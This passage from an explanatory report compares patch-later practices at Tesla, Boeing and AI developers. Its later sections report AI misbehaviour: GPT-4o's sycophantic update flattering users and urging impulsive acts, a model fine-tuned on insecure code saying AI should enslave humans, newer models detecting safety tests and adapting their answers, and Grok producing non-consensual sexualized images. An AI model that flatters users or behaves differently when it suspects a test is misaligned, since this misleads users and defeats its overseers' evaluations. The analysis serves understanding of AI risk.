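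But Tesla's rivals were selling to many of the same customers, and NHTSA found that they had been more careful, which is evidence against the idea that competition alone forces companies to cut corners. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal. When a driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused and came back on by themselves, which encouraged drivers to stay involved. Most competitors also gave their systems modest names containing words like "assist".

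Competition may have affected Tesla differently because it was a newcomer that needed to stand out. The ability to patch could also have made taking risks less expensive for Tesla than for carmakers that relied on dealers for fixes. Both ideas fit the facts, but so does the simpler explanation that Tesla's managers were more willing to take risks. Evidence from one unusual company isn't enough to separate these causes.

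Another possible reason is that Tesla expected to pay for little of the harm. Morris noted in 2021 that the driver remained liable for a crash because Full Self-Driving was officially only an assistance tool. A Florida jury later held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving Autopilot. In the worked example, a low private cost and a cheap patch were enough to make the carmaker ship too early even without a rival, and adding a rival made the problem worse.

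Tesla's record supports the case against patching in one respect, because the misuse of Autopilot was predictable. NHTSA called it "foreseeable", and competitors had already built stronger safeguards against it. Tesla did not need eight years of crashes to learn that drivers stop paying attention when a car steers itself. The usual defense of early release, that real use reveals faults no test would find, is therefore much less convincing for Autopilot, though it may hold for faults involving an odd parking gate or a shadow on the road.

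## Boeing's MCAS software and the fix that followed two crashes

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. A month after the first crash, Boeing officials told pilots that a software fix might be ready in about six weeks. The MAX kept flying, and the second crash came 15 weeks after the officials gave that estimate.

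Boeing can't update an airliner's software overnight, as Tesla can update a car's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has to approve new flight software, and somebody then has to load it onto each aircraft. Easy patching is therefore a weak explanation for why Boeing sold the MAX with a dangerous fault. But the hope of a quick patch did affect how Boeing and the FAA responded once they knew about the fault.

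### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Because a 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. A stall begins when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes so steep that the wings stop producing extra lift. In the last few degrees before a stall, a MAX pilot could pull the nose up more easily than the FAA's rules allow. In *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the aviation analyst Bjorn Fehrm (2020) writes that a pilot who knows about this quirk can fly the aircraft perfectly well, but Boeing still had to correct it to sell the MAX as an airliner.

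The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the plane's nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to 10 seconds. The pilot could move it back with a switch, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high.

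Fehrm traces this repetition to a few missing lines of code. Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabilizer. Speed Trim resets whenever the pilot adjusts the stabilizer, which suits its purpose. MCAS used the same rule, but it should have reset only after the angle of attack had fallen again. Each time the pilots adjusted the stabilizer to bring the nose back up, they also reset MCAS, which could then push the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times. Each push moved the stabilizer by the same amount regardless of its current position, so after several pushes the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling back on the controls.

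Boeing relied on one sensor because it had judged that MCAS would not be hazardous if it activated by mistake. According to Fehrm, Boeing had used single sensors for harmless functions on other aircraft without trouble, and a pilot could easily have handled one mistaken activation. Boeing's engineers wrongly judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. It had already analyzed how MCAS might fail, and it did not repeat the analysis after this change.

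Several Boeing employees questioned the safety of MCAS during its development, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such protection. Boeing's own tests had shown signs of the problem before release, so the usual defense of early release, that only real use reveals some faults, is weak for MCAS.

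### A rival aircraft and a promise about training

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which promised to use up to 15% less fuel than earlier aircraft. Boeing at first played down the threat. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees the company would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had changed its mind and had commitments for 496 of the re-engined 737s. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion.

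Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing advertised that pilots qualified on the previous 737 could move to the MAX without time in a flight simulator. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it agreed to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so the House committee calculated that such a requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract.

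This gave Boeing a strong reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA later approved a computer course for pilots that it expected to take about two hours.

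If MCAS malfunctioned, the only backup was a pilot who did not know it existed. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". This was a good reason to run more tests, although one slow reaction doesn't show how most pilots would respond. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents but, as far as the committee could find, never told the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

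The race with Airbus affected testing too. In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether a change to the aircraft's electronics has broken something else. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. This fits the economic models, in which a rival makes waiting more expensive. But Boeing cut testing on a product it could not patch cheaply, so competition can make a firm careless even when later repairs are slow and costly.

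### The alert that did not work

Boeing intended every MAX to have an AOA Disagree alert, which tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. But the supplier's software linked the alert to an optional display that most airlines did not buy, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem.

Boeing noticed the fault in the alert in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, when it would be updating the software anyway for a longer version of the aircraft. A Boeing employee whose job included representing the FAA's interests agreed to the delay. The company drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that did not work. A manual it supplied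 to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked.

Boeing replied in a public statement in May 2019 that its experts had reviewed the fault in 2017 and concluded that it did not make the aircraft less safe. Some evidence supports this. The FAA's acting head told the House committee that safety regulations did not require such an alert, although Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. The alert also had no control over MCAS, so it could not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

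Even so, the alert might have helped prevent the Lion Air crash. The day before, a mechanic had installed a secondhand angle-of-attack sensor that FAA (2020), citing the Indonesian investigators, describes as miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported warnings about airspeed and altitude but did not mention the stabilizer. An alert naming the angle-of-attack sensors could have led mechanics to the newly installed sensor before the aircraft took off again the next morning.

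Boeing's handling of the alert is a much closer match to shipping first and fixing later than its design of MCAS. The company knew about a fault, expected to fix it with software and kept selling the aircraft in the meantime. The difficulty of patching an airliner probably lengthened the delay, because every software update needs testing and official approval, so a company saves money by combining several changes into one. Boeing planned to leave the fault in place for about three years, whereas Mozilla can send out a small correction to Firefox within days.

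### The months between the crashes

On November 6, 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty angle-of-attack readings. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Boeing and the FAA both told pilots that if the stabilizer moved by itself, they should follow an existing procedure that ends with cutting its electric power. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft but removed it, later explaining that a term missing from the pilots' manuals might have confused them in an emergency. After airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a description of the system on November 10. Most MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS until then.

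On November 27 Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One official from Boeing said the company would finish its changes to MCAS in "a couple – maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing also rejected the criticism that a single failure could defeat MCAS, arguing that a trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup.

In early December the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force. The agency let the MAX continue to fly and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, about six months later than the Boeing official had suggested.

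Between the two crashes, Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAX jets, all with the same MCAS software, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which comes to around $2 billion for these deliveries.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA seems to have felt much urgency. On January 30, 2019, Boeing proposed requiring pilots only to read printed material about the revised MCAS, and claimed that the system did not affect flight safety. In February the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed the House committee's leaders, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Less than a month later, the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff. A sensor had failed, and MCAS had activated four times.

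China and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash. On March 12 the FAA found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next day, after satellite tracking showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and a part from the wreckage showed that the flaps had been up. MCAS works only when the flaps are up.

### What the FAA's forecast implied

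A forecast of 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. It looks less alarming once those crashes are spread over the 4,800 aircraft that the FAA expected to be flying and the 30 years that it expected them to last. As a rough calculation,

crash rate = 15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) = about 1 per 9,600 aircraft-years

where an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year. There were about 240 MAXs at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by March. If an average of 350 were in service for the seven months from December to July, they would complete about 204 aircraft-years, so

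chance of a crash before the fix = 204 ÷ 9,600 = about 2%

An official could reasonably have expected from this figure that the wait would end without another accident, but the figure depended heavily on the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. If one malfunction in 100 leads to a crash, 15 crashes imply 1,500 malfunctions, about two of which would occur before July. The FAA was in effect expecting two more malfunctions during the wait and relying on the pilots to save the aircraft both times.

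The next table keeps the same number of malfunctions and changes only how often pilots fail to respond correctly.

| Pilots who fail | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.06 | 65% |

The evidence available in December 2018 did not support a pilot failure rate as low as 1 in 100. MCAS had gone wrong on two known flights. One crashed, and the other survived with the help of a third pilot, which most flights don't have. Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly in the simulator, although the FAA apparently did not know that. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate of 1 in 2, and the emergency directive should have improved the odds.

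The Lion Air crash was a reason to doubt the forecast. If deliveries were fairly steady, the fleet had accumulated only about 170 aircraft-years by then. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was less than 2%, so either Lion Air had been extremely unlucky or the true rate was much higher. The FAA could have answered that its forecast applied to pilots who had received the directive, and the Lion Air crew had not. But then the lower rate depended entirely on how well a written warning would work in an emergency.

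An optimistic repair date can also make it seem much less risky to keep a plane flying. If Boeing had needed only six weeks from late November to fix MCAS, the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 0.3% at the FAA's rate. The fix took almost two years. If the MAX had kept flying throughout, with Boeing delivering new ones at the same pace, the chance would have been about 13% even if 99 in 100 pilots responded correctly. This comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because regulators demanded more changes after the second crash than they might have otherwise.

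### The FAA's defense and a later review

The FAA's main defense was that it follows the data and did not yet have enough of it. Stephen Dickson, who became its head later in 2019, told the House committee that no number of accidents is acceptable, but that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its forecast. Investigators did take a year to publish their final report. But Dickson later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided the design must change by the time it issued the emergency directive.

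Bahrami's other defense was that cockpit design always relies on pilots to do certain things. The directive did tell pilots to use a procedure that had worked on the flight before the crash. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people interact with machines, thought the directive was clearly insufficient. When a bad sensor triggers MCAS, pilots receive quite different warnings from those of an ordinary stabilizer failure, so they would take longer to recognize the problem. The directive listed many possible symptoms but did not explain MCAS or require any training on it.

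After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the FAA's method for estimating risk. The National Academies of Sciences published the review in 2022. The Columbian reports that the FAA refused to discuss its analysis of the MAX with the reviewers. They could therefore judge the method but not how well the FAA had used it in December 2018.

The reviewers made 13 recommendations. They wanted the FAA to show how much its results would change under different assumptions, collect better evidence on how crews behave in emergencies, and have independent experts check its analyses of serious incidents. They suggested nuclear power regulation as a model. They also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no regular training for others. The FAA welcomed the report and said the agency was reviewing it carefully.

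Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he chose one such assumption for an analysis of a different aircraft problem. He asked several pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a particular failure, got hugely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. A method like this can produce figures as exact as the 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths forecast for the MAX, even when one of the main inputs is little more than a guess.

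The FAA's rules also left it free not to ground the MAX. The FAA must at least order some corrective action when it forecasts more than 0.02 crashes over the life of a fleet. The forecast for the MAX was 770 times that, but the emergency directive already counted as corrective action.

### What the fix changed

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on November 18, 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. The FAA lists seven problems that Boeing and its supplier had to correct first.

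| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates once, then waits until the angle of attack has fallen |
| Repeated activations could overpower the pilots | A limit always leaves the pilots enough control of the nose |
| Crews could not manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
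| The disagreement alert was missing from most aircraft | The alert works on all of them |
| A rare computer failure could also move the stabilizer | A new monitor detects and stops wrong commands |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor | An extra check after each repair |

Fehrm argues that the second correction alone would have made MCAS safe and prevented both crashes. If so, the Boeing official's estimate of six weeks was not an absurd guess at how long the programming would take. But Boeing also had to show that the new software worked and that nothing else in the system was dangerous, which took far longer.

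Boeing first concentrated on when MCAS would activate and reset. As testing continued, the FAA widened its review to the entire Speed Trim system and the computers that run it. It found the rare computer failure shown in the table, which could force pilots to react quickly even when the sensors worked. An independent panel required Boeing to address possible processor and memory failures found in simulator tests, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had to add new monitors to detect them. The panel found the redesign safe after Boeing and the FAA had resolved this and 10 other issues.

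The repair had problems of its own. In January 2020 both flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, although it had started normally in simulators. In April Boeing said it had to correct two more software problems, one of which could also have moved the stabilizer. Regulators' scrutiny also led to the discovery that Boeing had run bundles of wires too close together in about 12 places, creating a small risk that a short circuit would leave the pilots unable to control the stabilizer. Boeing had to separate the bundles by hand on the aircraft it had already built.

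The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review. Testing a patch for longer usually prolongs the danger to users, but these aircraft were grounded while engineers looked for more faults, so the delay did not endanger passengers. It cost airlines and Boeing money instead, and Boeing alone lost roughly $20 billion.

In January 2020 Boeing also gave up the promise that had shaped MCAS, and recommended that all MAX pilots train in a simulator.

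In the four years after its return, no MAX had a fatal crash. The most serious accident was in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks while airlines inspected them. MCAS had no part in the accident, and a software update could not have fixed the defect.

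### Whether Boeing shipped first and fixed later

Boeing released MCAS without expecting to have to fix it, because its engineers believed that a mistaken activation would be harmless or that pilots would deal with it. The company looked no further because of its race with Airbus and its promise about training. It would probably have made the same mistakes even if updating airliners had been impossible.

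The prospect of a patch mattered more after the Lion Air crash. Bahrami confirmed to House staff that the FAA had decided the MAX could fly while the changes to MCAS were pending. He described the directive as temporary and the redesign as the real answer, "which [was] going to happen via software change". Officials would have found it much harder to defend letting the fleet fly if the remedy had been a new tail that would take Boeing two years to build.

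But the FAA might have waited to ground the MAX even if the remedy had not been software. In January 2013, aviation authorities grounded another new Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery fires. Both groundings followed a second event, and regulators may be reluctant to act on one accident. The FAA's faith in its pilots was another reason to wait, unrelated to software.

A quick fix is a weaker argument for continuing to fly than it seems. At the FAA's crash rate, with 190 deaths per crash and the earlier value of $13 million per life, each MAX in service carried an expected loss of about $700 a day. American Airlines lost an estimated $50,000 a day for each grounded MAX. Grounding looks far too expensive on these figures, but the expected loss rises to about $35,000 a day if half of all pilots would fail. Grounding also cost society less than $50,000 a day per plane, because other airlines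 would have taken some of the passengers and revenue. Grounding would then have been a close call or the better choice.

The length of the wait does not change this comparison. A fix that arrives in six weeks instead of seven months reduces the danger of flying, but it reduces the cost of grounding the planes in the same proportion. If Boeing really expected to finish in six weeks, it could have stopped deliveries until then and lost very little, since most of the profit would only have been delayed. But a shorter wait does not reduce the damage to a company's reputation when a regulator declares its best-selling aircraft unsafe. A patch that always seems to be a few weeks away gives the company a reason to hope that it can avoid that declaration altogether.

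## AI models that their developers can still change

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took about a day to replace a faulty AI model that hundreds of millions of people could use. No regulator had to approve the change, whereas the FAA had to approve the fix for the 737 MAX. Users didn't have to install anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. *Patching the Cloud* predicts that a vendor in this position will release earlier and with more defects. A developer can change a hosted model quickly, but it often can't find the fault or be sure that a change has removed it.

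### How a developer repairs a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce text. Developers set the weights by training the model on examples. If the model behaves badly, they can change the weights, or change only what goes into the model and what comes out.

The quickest repair is to change the model's instructions. A chatbot's developer puts these in the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. Editing it takes minutes and affects every new conversation. But the model's weights stay the same, so the underlying fault remains and may reappear in a long conversation or with a persistent user.

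Developers can also add filters. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks a request before the main model answers it or checks the answer before the user sees it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 990 harmful ones and misses 10, but it also blocks about 100,000 innocent ones. A company that loses customers because their innocent requests are blocked has a reason to loosen the filter.

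Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI shapes the model's behavior by choosing the signals and how much each counts.

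The last option is a rollback, in which the developer switches its servers back to the old weights. Users then lose the new version's improvements and get the old version's faults back.

### Why a behavior is harder to correct than a line of code

Fehrm could trace the repeated activation of MCAS to a few missing lines of code. Nobody can trace a chatbot's tendency to flatter people that way, because it is spread across billions of weights that also affect unrelated behavior. Researchers can reduce flattery by suppressing the patterns of activity that accompany it inside a model, but this can make the model worse at other tasks.

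Training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. It learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But it also began to give disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time.

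Fixes for ordinary software can have side effects too, but an engineer can usually run the program again on the input that broke it and see whether it now works. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and users will ask it things that nobody tested. The developer therefore has to judge a fix by sampling, which means collecting many answers and counting the bad ones. If a sample of n answers contains no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that

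failure rate < 3/n (approximately)

To show that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a fault at that rate would still affect 50,000 people every week.

This formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with users, which is becoming less safe to assume. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and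 adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognize a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that two leading Chinese models can also recognize tests.

A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results were wrong. But suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, then

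failure rate in tests = 0.04 × 1% = 0.04%

The developer would need about 7,500 tests, instead of 300, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It would also struggle to confirm a fix, because a drop in the measured failure rate after further training could mean that the training removed the fault or only that the model got better at recognizing tests.

Developers can make their tests more realistic, for example by giving the model believable data. They can also monitor how it behaves in real use, and OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. But monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

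### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. The model flattered users and, as OpenAI later admitted, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, published on May 2, and compared it to the reports that engineers write after an outage, though this one explained a fault in a chatbot's personality.

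According to the second account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding the model for a thumbs-up probably made the sycophancy worse.

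Most of OpenAI's checks before the release had gone well:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague unease because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

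A longer or larger trial might not have helped. In the earlier example of an app that deletes photos, a trial reveals the fault because users complain. Here, many users liked the fault, at least at first, and OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the model. A bigger trial could have made OpenAI even more confident in a bad update.

OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear there was a problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Everyone had the update for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, and some people had it for about five. OpenAI spent most of that time discovering the problem.

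The ChatGPT update exposed people for only five days, compared with eight years for Autopilot, but it exposed many more of them. If it led just 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users to do something they regretted, that would be 5,000 people, though nobody has a real count. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the new version endorsed harmful ideas. The rollback stopped it from giving more bad advice but couldn't reverse what people had already done. The older version wasn't free of the problem either, since there had been reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions before the update.

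OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

CrowdStrike made a similar mistake by taking less care with its small rule files than with new versions of its program. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it may have come to see them as routine. Neither account mentions competition or the ease of reversing an update as a reason for the release, though both could have influenced the decision.

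### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI ran into a different problem when it tried to replace GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu for most users. Many protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced within about a day that paying customers could have GPT-4o back, and admitted that the company had underestimated how much it mattered to people.

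About a week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In April, it had no such test and missed this side effect when it adjusted a model's personality to suit users.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after giving users two weeks' notice. It had first tried to remove the model about six months earlier. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. By then, families of some ChatGPT users had sued the company.

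The protests show that withdrawing a hosted model can be expensive even when it is technically easy. Customers usually welcome a fix for a browser that crashes, but if they have grown fond of a model, its developer may lose them by taking it away. More customers are likely to become attached the longer the model is available, so a developer that releases a model early because it can always withdraw it later could find that its own customers oppose the withdrawal. Many of the protesters valued the model's warmth or its writing and may not have wanted its flattery, but OpenAI couldn't easily give them those qualities without the rest of its personality.

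### Images that had already spread

The GPT-4o update mainly harmed people who had chosen to use ChatGPT. But in late December 2025, people on the social network X began using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized pictures of others. X had introduced a feature that let anyone edit a photo on the site by asking Grok. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some chose photos of children. Grok posted the results publicly.

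The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of the images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That is about 190 images a minute, or more than 11,000 for every hour before the fix.

On January 9, 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it but didn't make the images less harmful. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. But Reuters reporters later got Grok to make sexualized images of people even after telling it that those people had not consented.

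The fix could prevent new images, and X could delete posts, but neither could remove the copies that people had already saved or shared elsewhere. A woman in one of the pictures couldn't know how many copies there were. Many of the victims were bystanders who had never used Grok.

xAI could have foreseen this. Apps for making fake nude pictures had existed for years, and the developers of other large image generators already tried to block such requests. It did not have to release the feature to millions of people to discover that some of them would abuse it.

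### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models instead of developing a very powerful one in private and then releasing it. The company released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months in 2019. It argues that gradual release gives people, businesses and governments time to adapt while AI is still fairly weak, and that developers learn things from real use that they couldn't learn in a laboratory.

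The GPT-4o case partly supports this. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Laboratory tests could not have revealed this habit before people formed it.

OpenAI says that it tests extensively before release for severe dangers it knows about, such as help with biological weapons, and relies more on real use to find subtle changes in tone or style. This division is sensible if the company can tell the two kinds of problem apart in advance. But in April 2025 it treated a change in personality as a matter of style, and then had to admit that the change could affect people's mental health.

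Critics object that the public never agreed to take part in the experiment. Some also doubt that OpenAI is careful enough for the argument to hold. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Another objection is that each release pushes rivals to hurry. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google rushed to produce its own chatbot in response. Society may then get less time to adapt than if everyone had waited. OpenAI could reply that somebody would have started the race anyway, and that it was better to start while the models were weak.

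Much depends on whether developers wait to learn from one model before releasing the next. If a harm takes six months to become visible and a company releases a new model every two months, it will have released two more models and be about to release a third before anybody learns what was wrong with the first. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was blatant. Growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, or a gradual loss of skill in people who rely on one for their work, would take much longer to notice.

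### Pressure to test less

Some evidence that competition has shortened testing comes from people who did the tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for severe dangers into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

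In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, down from several months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

The sources in both reports were mostly anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company. Shorter testing is not always worse, because an automated system can test a model on more questions in a day than a team of people could in months. But before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the automated tests looked good, and only the people who talked to the model sensed a problem. Having less time before a release reduces this kind of human testing the most.

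Developers' safety rules also account for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

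In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics of this clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy had a similar clause, under which it would also urge the US government to regulate.

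The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model already gives criminals everything they need to plan an attack, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. The reasoning is much weaker for harm that grows with the number of users. A rival's flattering chatbot does nothing to protect people who use ChatGPT, so total harm rises if both companies lower their standards. The framework deals mainly with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the reasoning is somewhat persuasive, though even there a second supplier could make an attack easier.

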